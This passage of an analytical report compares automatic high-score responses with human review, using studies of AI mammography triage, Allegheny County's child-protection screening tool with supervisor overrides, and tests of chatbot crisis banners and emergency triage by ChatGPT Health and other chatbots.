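| Specificity (share of women without cancer not recalled) | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| False-positive recalls | 2,107 | 1,578 |
| Screenings that radiologists read | 114,421 | 42,836 |

Radiologists' workload fell by 62.6% and false positives by 25.1%. Sensitivity was slightly lower but met the study's test for being no worse. The difference was small partly because the researchers had set the recall threshold to match radiologists' sensitivity in another group of women. At face value, the simulated programme missed 12 more cancers and avoided 529 needless recalls, or about 44 for each extra cancer missed.

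Very little of the saved work came from the top band. The simulated design recalled 2,357 women in total (779 with cancer and 1,578 without), so the unread top band held at most that many, or about 3% of the 71,585 screenings that radiologists no longer had to read. A programme could have radiologists read every high-scoring screening and still keep nearly all of the saving.

The better argument for skipping the radiologist is that they might wrongly clear a woman who has cancer. Speed is a weak argument, because reading a mammogram takes far less time than arranging a recall, and an extra day seldom makes a difference when a cancer may have been growing for months.

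### What the highest scores contain

A much larger Norwegian study lets us estimate how dangerous such a top band is. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran a different AI system on 1,017,208 past examinations. The highest-scoring 1% contained 63.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the highest 3% contained 81.5%. The lowest-scoring 70% contained only 1.8% of them, but about a third of the interval cancers.

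Those figures describe how many cancers fall in the band, not how many women in the band have cancer. The top 1% contains about 10,170 examinations and 3,942 cancers, including interval cancers, so about 39% of the women had cancer. In the next 2%, the share falls to about 6%. Sending the whole top 1% for tests would therefore mean testing more women without cancer than with it. That could still be reasonable, because missing a cancer does much more harm than an unnecessary recall, which justifies a low threshold for action. Radiologists also have a low threshold. In the same records, only about 18% of the women they recalled had cancer.

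The study also contains some evidence that radiologists' review misses cancers. Of the 344 interval cancers in the top 3%, both radiologists had scored 226 as negative. In another 60 cases, one radiologist had been slightly suspicious, and the programme recalled only 8 of those women. Some of these cancers may not have been visible yet, so a recall might have found nothing. Hovda and colleagues considered sending the whole top 1% to the meeting where radiologists discuss doubtful cases. This remedy would keep people involved and raise the share of examinations discussed from 8.8% to only 9.2%.

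Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022) compared 11 ways to divide the work in *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, using 122,969 examinations. When the AI system alone recalled 3.2% of women, the same share as the radiologists, it found 555 (74%) of the 752 cancers they had found. It also flagged 44 women who later had interval cancers. Even if further tests had found all 44 cancers, the total would have been 599, still fewer than the radiologists' 752.

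Two of the other arrangements are directly relevant to where human judgement should go. In both, nobody read the mammograms with scores in the lower half, and radiologists did 63% less reading than usual. The only difference was which patients' mammograms went to a second radiologist.

| Scores from 6 to 7.5 | Scores above 7.5 | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | Two radiologists | 3,028 | 731 |
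| Two radiologists | One radiologist | 2,842 | 655 |

Moving the second reader from the middling scores to the high ones found 76 more cancers and led to 186 more recalls. About four in ten of the extra recalls found cancer, which is a good result, so Larsen and colleagues prefer two radiologists for high scores. The comparison is evidence against the habit of giving middling cases the most attention, at least where many dangerous cases score near the top and one reader can miss them. It does not show what would happen if nobody read the mammograms with the very highest scores.

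Simulations like these reuse decisions that radiologists made without seeing an AI score. A radiologist who knew that an examination had scored 10 might look harder or trust the score too much. The researchers also have to guess what would have happened to women whom the real programme never recalled. If the AI system flags an interval cancer, nobody knows whether the clinic would have found it.

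### What Copenhagen and Sweden did with high scores

When the Copenhagen region introduced AI into its breast screening programme in November 2021, radiologists still read every examination, and no woman was recalled on an AI score alone. According to *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, by Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, one radiologist read the examinations the AI scored as likely normal (up to 5, and later up to 7), and two radiologists with AI support read the rest.

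The study compared 60,751 women screened before the change with 58,246 screened after it. The share of women recalled fell from 3.09% to 2.46%, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Screening found cancer in 0.82% of women, up from 0.70%. Radiologists did 33.5% fewer readings, roughly half the reduction in the simulation.

The increase in cancers is the less certain part of this result. Women in the later group had typically waited 993 days since their previous screening, compared with 845 in the earlier group, which gave cancers nearly five more months to grow. About half of the increase was in non-invasive tumours, some of which might never have caused trouble. Lauritzen said in Applied Radiology's *AI Improves Breast Cancer Screening With Fewer False Positives* that researchers still needed to study long-term outcomes and make sure that overdiagnosis did not rise. The fall in false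 positives is more convincing, since a longer gap between screenings would not obviously cause it.

Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI, which avoids the problem of changing patients. In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations that scored from 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The trial's registered plan made recall the default for the highest-scoring 1%, but radiologists could override it before a woman was recalled if they saw an obvious false positive.

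Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)*, reported that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. False-positive rates were 1.5% and 1.4%, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* on interval cancers, which appear after screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, enough to show that AI screening was no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

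| Programme | Lowest scores | Highest scores | Reduction in reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish simulation | No radiologist | No radiologist, automatic recall | 62.6% |
| Copenhagen's programme | One radiologist | Two radiologists with AI support | 33.5% |
| MASAI | One radiologist | Two radiologists, with recall as the default for the top 1% | 44% |

MASAI is strong evidence for concentrating radiologists on the mammograms with the highest scores. It cannot show how much the radiologists' readings of those mammograms added, because no group of women in the trial went straight from a high score to further tests. A trial that randomly assigned women with the top 1% of scores to automatic recall or double reading could measure this while taking little of radiologists' time.

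### Summoning a person or replacing one

Sending an ambulance, calling in a catheter team and recalling a patient after a mammogram are all fixed responses that hand the decision to someone with more information than the original reviewer would have had. A paramedic can examine the patient, a cardiologist can see the arteries, and a clinic can take more images and a biopsy before anyone recommends surgery. A false alarm takes up time, causes worry and sometimes leads to an invasive test, but the system does not go straight from a score to treatment.

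An account ban or a refused command can instead replace the person, and that response stands unless someone later complains or looks for the mistake. The Philadelphia trial shows how easily a design can change from one kind to the other. The same pharmacist and prescriber were available either way, but the block left the prescriber to phone the pharmacist. Chatbots that respond to a crisis with a hotline number similarly leave the user to phone for help.

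A fixed response that summons someone does little good if nobody can come. The diabetic patient who waited 10 hours was in a system full of clinicians. Each false alarm also occupies staff the next patient needs, which is why England reviews so many calls just below its top band. Designers therefore have to know how soon the person will arrive, whether that person can change the outcome, and who goes without help in the meantime. A seven-minute wait with instructions over the telephone may be the best anyone can offer for a cardiac arrest, but a radiologist could have looked at a suspicious mammogram first.

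## Child-protection call screening: what people change in the top band

In the Swedish mammography trial, recall was the default for the highest scores, but a radiologist could override it. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screens child-protection reports in a similar way. Software marks the highest-scoring reports for investigation, but a supervisor can decide not to investigate. Published records show roughly how often supervisors do this and what happened to the children afterwards, so this is a rare case where we can measure what people add in a top band.

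### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

When someone reports a concern about a child in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, a call screener gathers the details and recommends whether to send an investigator to the home. A supervisor makes the decision. Since August 2016, both have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The model uses hundreds of items from government records, such as earlier reports about the family and the parents' criminal history. It converts the estimate into a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest). If a report involves several children, it gets the highest child's score.

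The first version of the screening tool also predicted whether someone would report the child again. Allegheny County dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, according to a 2024 research summary by its Department of Human Services.

Staff see one of three displays, which Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, describe as follows:

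| What staff see | When they see it | Default |
|---|---|---|
| "High-risk protocol", with no number | Score of 18 to 20, and at least one child aged 16 or under | Investigate |
| "Low-risk protocol", with no number | Score of 1 to 12, and every child aged 7 or over | Do not investigate |
| A number from 1 to 20 | Any other report with a score | None |

Supervisors can override either default. The county originally called the top display a "mandatory screen-in", but *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) explains that even then it did not require anyone to investigate. A person therefore decides every case, and the software determines only what happens if nobody objects.

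The top band is large, with about a quarter of the children in these reports in 2019 and 2020. Removal is also far from certain for a child with a high score. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool elsewhere, reports a predicted chance of removal of 48% for a child who scores 20 and 14% for one who scores 15.

State law also requires the county to investigate every report of abuse, including physical and sexual abuse, whatever the score, and nobody can override that requirement. The tool's defaults apply only to the other reports, about four in five, which concern problems such as neglect, truancy or parents' drug use.

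The county still uses the tool, according to its undated web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

### What the default changed

Before 2016, staff had to search the records themselves and had no standard way to weigh what they found. According to an older version of the Allegheny County Department of Human Services page, an analysis at the time showed that staff declined to investigate 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones. The county thought software could make these decisions better informed and more consistent.

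Later studies suggest that staff had been declining even more of the highest-risk cases: 42% according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) and 49% according to Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's 2023 evaluation. The three analyses probably define the highest-risk group differently.

The 2023 evaluation compares the period from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool was in use, with the year starting in October 2019. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince used the later model to score children from the earlier period, so that they could compare similar groups.

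| Score group | Default | Investigated before the tool | Investigated with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk protocol | Do not investigate | 31% | 19% |
| Other low scores | None | 36% | 27% |
| Medium scores | None | 47% | 40% |
| High scores below the top band | None | 52% | 53% |
| High-risk protocol | Investigate | 51% | 82% |

The share of children staff investigated hardly changed just below the top band, where staff saw a high score but no default. In the top band, the share rose by 31 percentage points, or 21 after adjusting for differences between the two periods. The default probably did more than the score to change decisions about high-risk children. But the county changed several other policies between the two periods, and the COVID-19 pandemic began during the second.

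### How often supervisors override it

Supervisors overrode about a quarter of the tool's default decisions to investigate in an early study, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' research summary. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a higher override rate in the tool's first 17 months, when staff investigated 66% of the cases the software had marked for mandatory investigation.

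In the 2023 evaluation, staff did not investigate 928 of the 5,113 top-band children (18%). This is only an approximate override rate because it counts children rather than decisions. A family with three children counts three times, and a child can appear again after a later report. Staff departed from the low-risk default about as often, investigating 339 of 1,741 children (19%). The differences in method make it hard to tell whether overrides of the high-risk default have become rarer.

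Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also followed the top-band children for 180 days.

| Top-band children | Number | Removed from home within 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool, investigated | 3,505 | 12.4% |
| Before the tool, not investigated | 3,399 | 7.1% |
| With the tool, investigated | 4,185 | 9.3% |
| With the tool, not investigated | 928 | 2.8% |

With the tool in use, courts removed about 26 of the 928 children whom staff had not investigated. Before the tool, uninvestigated children accounted for 36% of all removals in the top band. That share fell to 6%, partly because staff declined far fewer cases. But the removal rate among declined cases also fell by more than half, while the rate among investigated children fell by only a quarter. Supervisors may therefore have become better at choosing which high-risk families not to investigate.

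The results look less favourable when measured by new reports. Within 180 days, the county received another report about 36% of the top-band children whom staff had not investigated, close to the 40% for those they had investigated.

The general fall in removals also does not show that the tool made children safer. After adjustment, removals following an investigation fell by about a third among children in the reports the tool was meant for. They also fell by about a third after abuse reports, which the county had to investigate with or without the tool.

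### Why a later removal is an imperfect test

The removal rate makes overrides look safer than they are, because the evidence for a removal usually comes from an investigation. If staff do not investigate, a child in danger may stay at home until somebody makes another report. The fact that courts did not remove 97% of the children therefore does not show that supervisors were right about them.

An investigation can also prevent a removal. Suppose an investigator finds that a mother is struggling with addiction and arranges treatment, and the child stays safely at home. In the records, this success looks the same as a case where the family never needed help.

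Caseworkers and judges can make the wrong decision about removing a child. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, cite research elsewhere which found that, among children with the same potential for future maltreatment at home, calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children. A model that predicts removals accurately could reproduce that bias. In Allegheny, investigators and caseworkers do not see the score, so at least it cannot directly influence the outcome it predicts.

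Also, the model estimates what may happen over two years, while the supervisor decides whether this report justifies an investigation now. *Better Together* gives the example of a child with a long history in the system, who would probably get a high score. If the new allegation, even if true, would not count as abuse or neglect under state law, staff should not investigate. If the child were later removed from home, that would not prove that the supervisor was wrong to screen out the call.

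Other measures have similar problems. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action or if somebody reported the child again within two months. By that standard, accuracy improved after the county introduced the tool, although part of the gain later faded. But a new report soon after an investigation could also mean the investigation had not helped. New reports may have become slightly more common among children whom staff did not investigate, mainly those aged 4 to 6. The county had just stopped requiring home visits for many children of that age, so the tool may not have been the cause.

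Injuries are a more direct measure of harm. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Grimon and Mills (2022) found in a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, that giving staff access to a risk score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. The score came without a default, so the trial supports giving staff the score but does not show whether overriding a default helps. A county could test that directly by investigating a random sample of the families whom supervisors had decided to leave alone, but this would put some families through an investigation that a supervisor thought unnecessary.

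### When the software showed the wrong score

A technical fault produced some of the best evidence on whether staff can resist a mistaken score. During the tool's first months, some database searches wrongly returned zeros, so the model scored some families using incorrect information. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. They analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the law required staff to investigate.

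Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so, but some errors moved a case into or out of the top band. Staff investigated 66% of all cases that the software marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. An automatic rule would have sent an investigator to every wrongly marked family, while staff spared 43% of them. But staff also declined many of the correctly marked cases, so only part of that 43% reflects an ability to tell right scores from wrong ones. The gap between 66% and 57% may be modest partly because many of the errors were small and not obvious, such as an 18 displayed for a family that should have scored 17.

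Staff were much better at noticing when the score understated the danger. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened cases for more than half of the understated group, compared with 15% of the others they visited in that range. When a case belonged in the top band, staff were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even when that score was more than 12 points too low.

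A fixed response in the top band would have prevented people from rejecting the false alarms. If the software had also closed the low-scoring cases automatically, some high-risk children would have had no investigation. Here, human review was most useful for cases the software had wrongly placed in a lower band.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff resisted the wrong scores. Staff had the caller's account and could open the original records, which still contained the correct family history. They also had time to read those records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score may be less able to make them without one.

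Staff may not have realised that the displayed score was wrong. They could read the records that the correct score summarised, so their decisions could match the correct score even if they never questioned the displayed one. A supervisor who saw only the displayed score would not have had this protection. Alarm engineers insist on independent sensors to get the same protection.

Kawakami and colleagues (2022) later observed and interviewed the county's call screeners. According to a research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the screeners used details of the allegation to work out what was probably happening in a family, then decided how much to rely on the score. But they did not know which information went into the score or how much each item counted, so some reran the tool with slightly different data to find out. Some also felt pressure to follow the tool's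 recommendations, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. The right to override the tool may therefore be a weaker safeguard than it appears.

### Racial disparities

Researchers disagree about whether the tool or the staff made the system fairer to Black families, in large part because they compare different things.

Cheng and colleagues (2022), at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the staff's decisions with those the tool alone would have produced. The tool suggested investigating nearly a third of cases involving Black children and less than 21% of those involving white children, according to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, a news digest. Staff reduced the difference. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) treats this as evidence that workers corrected the algorithm's bias by overriding its mistakes.

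Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They instead compared decisions before and after the county introduced it. Before the tool, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool reduced that gap by 31%, and by 48% among children with the same score. It also reduced the gap in removals after an investigation by about 48%. The effects were concentrated among high-risk reports, where the default applies. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool for the county.

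Both findings can be true. People using the tool may treat families more equally than people alone or the tool alone would. If the top band were automatic, the tool's score alone would determine the outcome for the highest-scoring families, so Cheng and colleagues' comparison is relevant even though the county has never used the tool that way.

The 2023 evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also finds that the default made decisions in the top band more equal. Before the tool, staff investigated an adjusted 59% of the Black children in that band and 52% of the white children. With the tool, they investigated 78% of each group. Across all score groups, the adjusted gap narrowed from 5.0 to 3.4 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance.

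Without adjustment, however, the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates roughly doubled. The rate rose from 42% to 43% for white children and from 49% to 57% for Black children. The adjusted figures compare children who are similar in score and other respects. If Black children score high more often, a default applied equally to children with equal scores can still lead to investigations of more Black families. Other changes may also have contributed, and Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the overall gap narrowed when they used a different method and a longer period. The evidence that the tool reduced disparities is therefore stronger for children with similar scores than for children overall.

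Narrower racial gaps do not necessarily mean better decisions, since a county could close them by investigating more white families without good reason. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore counted errors, using later removals to judge which decisions were wrong. Missed cases and needless investigations both became less common for Black and white children. This supports the tool, but the finding depends on removal being a good measure of which decisions were right.

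### A default in place of a fixed response

An override leaves the decision with a person but changes what happens if that person does nothing. In Allegheny, an investigation of a top-band report goes ahead unless a supervisor overrides it. This makes it harder to miss a dangerous case through inattention, while someone who knows why the score is misleading can still stop the investigation.

If the county had ended the override in 2019, it would have investigated another 928 children over about a year. Even without those investigations, courts removed 26 of them from their homes within 180 days. If the 928 had been as likely to be removed as the top-band children whom staff did investigate, courts would have removed about 87. On those figures, the county would have investigated between 11 and 36 more children for each one removed.

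Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss and a false alarm would each do. According to an Associated Press article republished by the Pulitzer Center, ignoring a report of neglect could end in a child's death, while scrutinising a family could set it up for separation. Both errors do severe harm, so under the cost model even a fairly high probability of danger may not justify skipping review.

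In the same county, the response to the abuse reports is fixed. In the 2023 evaluation, investigations of those reports led to services for 17% of the children, compared with 51% in the tool's top band. Of 433 children in abuse reports with scores in the low-risk group, only about five received services. Lawmakers chose the abuse reports for the severity of the allegation, whereas the tool selects cases by probability. Lawmakers may reasonably accept many fruitless visits to avoid missing a child in immediate danger, but a screener who doubts a particular report cannot stop the visit.

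A default with an override suits decisions that can wait until somebody has read the case. That could include many account bans, though not the treatment of a cardiac arrest. A platform could make a ban the default for the worst-scoring accounts and have a moderator read the messages before it took effect. The moderator would need the power to cancel the ban directly, unlike the prescribers in Philadelphia, who had to telephone a pharmacist to get past an unusual block.

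Staff also need to learn from their overrides. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny's call screeners rarely found out what had happened to the families they assessed, so they had little opportunity to improve. In 2024, the county planned to give them feedback on which kinds of override improve decisions and which make them worse. It could also monitor the override rate. If the rate fell from 18% to almost nothing, the scores might have become much better, or supervisors might have stopped reading the cases and started accepting the default automatically.

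## Tests of whether chatbots' crisis messages appear in the gravest cases

In Allegheny County, a supervisor can read the file before a top-band response goes ahead. When a chatbot's software detects that a user may be suicidal, it usually shows a banner with a crisis line's number without anyone reading the conversation first.

It makes sense for chatbots to show crisis messages without human review, because an unnecessary message does so little harm that the software should show it at the slightest sign of danger. Researchers have tested whether chatbots show them when someone is in danger and whether people act on such messages.

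### What California requires of companion chatbots

California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm before the chatbots may talk to users (LegiScan, *Bill Text*). The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a hotline or crisis text line if they express suicidal thoughts of any severity. The provision does not require a person to read the conversation.

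Operators must publish the protocol on their websites. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many crisis notices they issued (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). Individuals can sue for damages of at least $1,000 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*).

The annual count will be hard to interpret, because it covers only the notices that appeared. An operator whose software misses half the users in danger would report fewer notices than one whose software misses nobody, and could seem to have fewer users in crisis.

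The law may also fail to cover some chatbots that people confide in. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature contrasts companion chatbots such as Replika with general-use models such as ChatGPT.

### Whether people act on a crisis message

There is little evidence that automatic crisis messages change what people do. Search engines have shown helpline notices since 2010, and Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, looked for an effect on later searches. Google showed the notices in all four places studied, while Bing showed them only in the United States and Britain. In Hong Kong, 75% of Google users who had searched about suicide did so again, compared with 70% of Bing users, who saw no notice. In Taiwan, the figures were 76% and 80%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

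Cheng and Yom-Tov found no sign that the notices did harm and concluded that any benefit to searching behaviour was small. However, search logs don't show whether someone phoned the number in the notice, so the study could have missed the effect that matters most.

Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, followed 1,580 users of Koko, an app where people help each other with distressing thoughts. The system had identified these users' posts as signs of a crisis. All of them saw a list of crisis services, and half were also assigned to be asked how likely they were to use it. Those who were reluctant could then read short answers to common worries, such as the fear that a call would bring the police.

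In a follow-up survey some hours later, 48.9% of respondents assigned to the extra step said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the other respondents. Only 41% of participants responded. If non-respondents are counted as not having used a service, the figures fall to about 20% and 16%. Every participant saw the list, so the trial shows that adding to a crisis message can help, but not what the message achieves alone.

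A Dutch helpline tried a similar addition without success. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts and were reluctant to make contact to receive either a message tailored to their reason or the usual advice. Of those who finished, 33.1% followed the link to the helpline after the tailored message and 35.7% after the usual advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

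Both figures are well above normal, since fewer than 10% of people who take the helpline's online self-test go on to its contact page. The trial ended with a choice between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", which may have helped more than any wording did. But the participants had volunteered for a study and stayed to the end, so they may have been more willing to seek help in the first place. Those who did not want to talk most often said their problems did not seem serious enough, and a banner with a phone number does little to change that belief.

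Koko's system is also a working example of a three-band design. When its classifier flagged a post as a crisis with a confidence above 0.95, the software acted without human review. Three trained moderators judged the less certain posts in 77 seconds on average, which suggests that human review of a suicidal message can be quick if staff are ready.

The classifier was a bigger limitation than the moderators' speed. In a test on more than 10,000 posts, 90% of the posts the classifier flagged were real crises, but it found only 64% of the crises. Jaroszewski and colleagues describe the confidence score as applying to posts the classifier had flagged, so the posts it missed apparently reached neither the automatic response nor the moderators.

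### How ChatGPT Health handled emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, doctors and researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), they wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. They collected 960 responses by running each of the 60 versions 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care.

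Each prompt required the chatbot to choose one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had decided the right answers beforehand. They accepted only one answer for half the vignettes and either of two neighbouring answers for the rest.

The result that drew most attention was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of clear emergencies. That figure comes from 64 responses to two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. After a reviewer questioned the small sample, the researchers added four textbook emergencies, and the chatbot made no errors on them. The supplement to Ramaswamy and colleagues' study gives the counts:

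| Emergency | Responses that advised waiting 24 to 48 hours |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke | 0 of 32 |
| Severe allergic reaction | 0 of 32 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 0 of 32 |
| Tear in the aorta | 0 of 32 |

Across all six scenarios, the rate is 17%. Neither 17% nor 51.6% estimates how often the chatbot misses emergencies in real use, because the researchers did not choose the scenarios to match the emergencies users bring to it. A reviewer also objected that the figure of 960 responses overstated the amount of testing, since changing details such as the patient's race hardly affected the answers. The main finding for clear emergencies is close to one failure repeated 28 times.

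In the asthma case, the chatbot identified a raised level of carbon dioxide in the blood, an early sign that breathing is failing, but advised waiting because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It had detected the danger and rated it too low, so a design that responds automatically only to the top rating would not have acted.

### Whether the crisis banners ran opposite to risk

ChatGPT Health also has a fixed response for suicidal users. A banner headed "Help is available" appears below the chatbot's answer and links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), senior researcher Girish Nadkarni said these alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". If that were generally true, users at higher risk would be less likely to see the banner, and it would be a misleading guide to who is in danger.

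The claim is based on 224 responses to seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, again in two versions with 16 variations each. The supplement sorts the scenarios by severity. Passive thoughts are a wish to be dead or not to wake up, while active thoughts are about killing oneself. Having a method in mind signals greater danger. The last column gives the results with one disputed scenario moved from the active group to the passive one.

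| Type of suicidal thoughts | Banners with medical data | Banners without medical data | Total | Total after moving one scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active, with a method | 0 of 48 | 16 of 48 | 16 of 96 (17%) | 16 of 96 (17%) |
| Active, no method | 16 of 48 | 7 of 48 | 23 of 96 (24%) | 0 of 64 (0%) |
| Passive | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 32 (6%) | 25 of 64 (39%) |

Under the researchers' classification, banners were rarest for passive suicidal thoughts, the least severe group, but somewhat more common for active thoughts without a method than for those with one. Banners therefore did not simply become less common as severity rose.

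The disputed scenario is titled "Passive suicidal ideation after antidepressant failure", but the supplement lists it as active. It accounts for all 23 banners in the middle row. If the title is right, the least severe group received the most banners, which looks more like an inversion, although the middle group received none. The title is probably wrong, because Ramaswamy and colleagues' reply to the reviewers quotes the patient's words, "haven't thought through how I would do it", which suggest active thoughts without a method.

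Two scenarios produced 39 of the 41 banners. In one, the patient had a method in mind, and the banner appeared 16 times out of 16 when the message contained only symptoms and history. When the researchers added normal laboratory results, it appeared 0 times out of 16, although the patient was in just as much danger. In the other, disputed scenario, adding medical data raised the count from 7 to 16.

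The apparent inversion depends on these two scenarios. If the first had triggered the banner as often with laboratory results as without them, the group with a method would have had 32 banners and the middle group 23. In the versions without medical data, banners were most common for the most severe group and absent for the least severe. The physicians' ratings of urgency are another way to order the cases. The physicians accepted the emergency department as a suitable answer for three of the seven scenarios, and the banner appeared in 17% of responses to those three and 20% of responses to the other four.

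The banner therefore appeared erratically, and "inverted" is too strong as a general description. Ramaswamy and colleagues use the phrase "paradoxically inverted" in their reply to the reviewers, but in the same reply they report finding no systematic relationship between the banner and severity. They ran the added scenarios on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main test, and OpenAI may have changed the software in between.

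An erratic banner is still a serious problem. All 224 messages described suicidal thoughts, which trigger the notice under SB 243, but 183 of them got no banner. Of the 96 messages from patients who had a method in mind, 80 got none. An unnecessary banner does so little harm that this does not seem like a sensible compromise between misses and false alarms.

The counts cover only the banner, and a written answer can urge someone to get help without it. On the clear psychiatric cases in the main test, the chatbot's answer was less urgent than the physicians' in only 1 of 64 responses. The chatbot may have detected a danger that the banner's trigger missed. If so, OpenAI could improve the banner by linking it to the chatbot's assessment, though the two would then make the same mistakes.

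### The objection to forced choices

Critics argue that the test's format produced much of the measured triage failure, because real users do not ask for a single-letter answer and real chatbots can ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They used other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work.

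Researchers wrote an asthma case and asked each of five models for advice 25 times in each of two formats, one that required choosing a letter and one that allowed a free answer. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to choose a letter and all 25 times when it could answer freely. Gemini 3 Flash did so 6 times with letters and 25 times without, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0 and 25 times. Two Claude models correctly recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

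This result reversed when the researchers tested six models on Ramaswamy and colleagues' original vignettes. Before that test, it had looked like strong evidence that ordinary conversation would remove the failure, and an earlier version of the paper said so. The table shows the four vignettes behind the 51.6% figure.

| How the question was put | How the model answered | Emergencies under-triaged |
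|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original wording, without the answer rules | Freely | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Freely | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

Fraile Navarro and colleagues have withdrawn the general claim that natural conversation fixes chatbots' triage errors. They now argue only that the measured rate depends heavily on the format, and the table supports this. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. A typical free-text answer advised the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high. Two of the six tested models also served as judges, and they usually scored such answers as "24 to 48 hours", although a patient who followed the advice might reach hospital that evening.

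The scoring may not explain all of the difference between formats, since each format produced new answers and the advice itself could have changed. The correct answer for the asthma case is also debatable. The physician who checked a sample of the scoring did not agree that a patient who could still speak in full sentences had to go to the emergency department. That is one doctor's opinion against that of the three who set the answers, but it bears on 28 of the 33 errors.

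An OpenAI spokesperson made a related objection, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company also told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health was meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. Only a limited number of users had access at the time, and OpenAI said it was still improving the model's safety before a wider release.

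This reply is reasonable for the asthma case, where a question about the patient's breathing might have changed the advice. It is weaker for the banner, because someone who has written about suicide has already provided the information needed to show it. However, the test messages read like forms, and half of them included a table of laboratory results. The banner may work better in ordinary conversation, which the study did not test.

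### Fifteen chatbots and psychiatric emergencies

A larger test of psychiatric cases found a much lower rate of missed emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 vignettes, a quarter of them emergencies. The cases covered suicide risk, psychosis, eating disorders, confusion and danger to others. A language model wrote the vignettes, and a psychiatrist screened them. For each vignette, the chatbot received all the relevant facts in one long message and chose among four levels of urgency.

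The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. With so few vignettes, the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 16%. When the researchers instead counted a vignette as an emergency if at least three-quarters of clinicians had rated it as one, the chatbots under-triaged 35 of 430.

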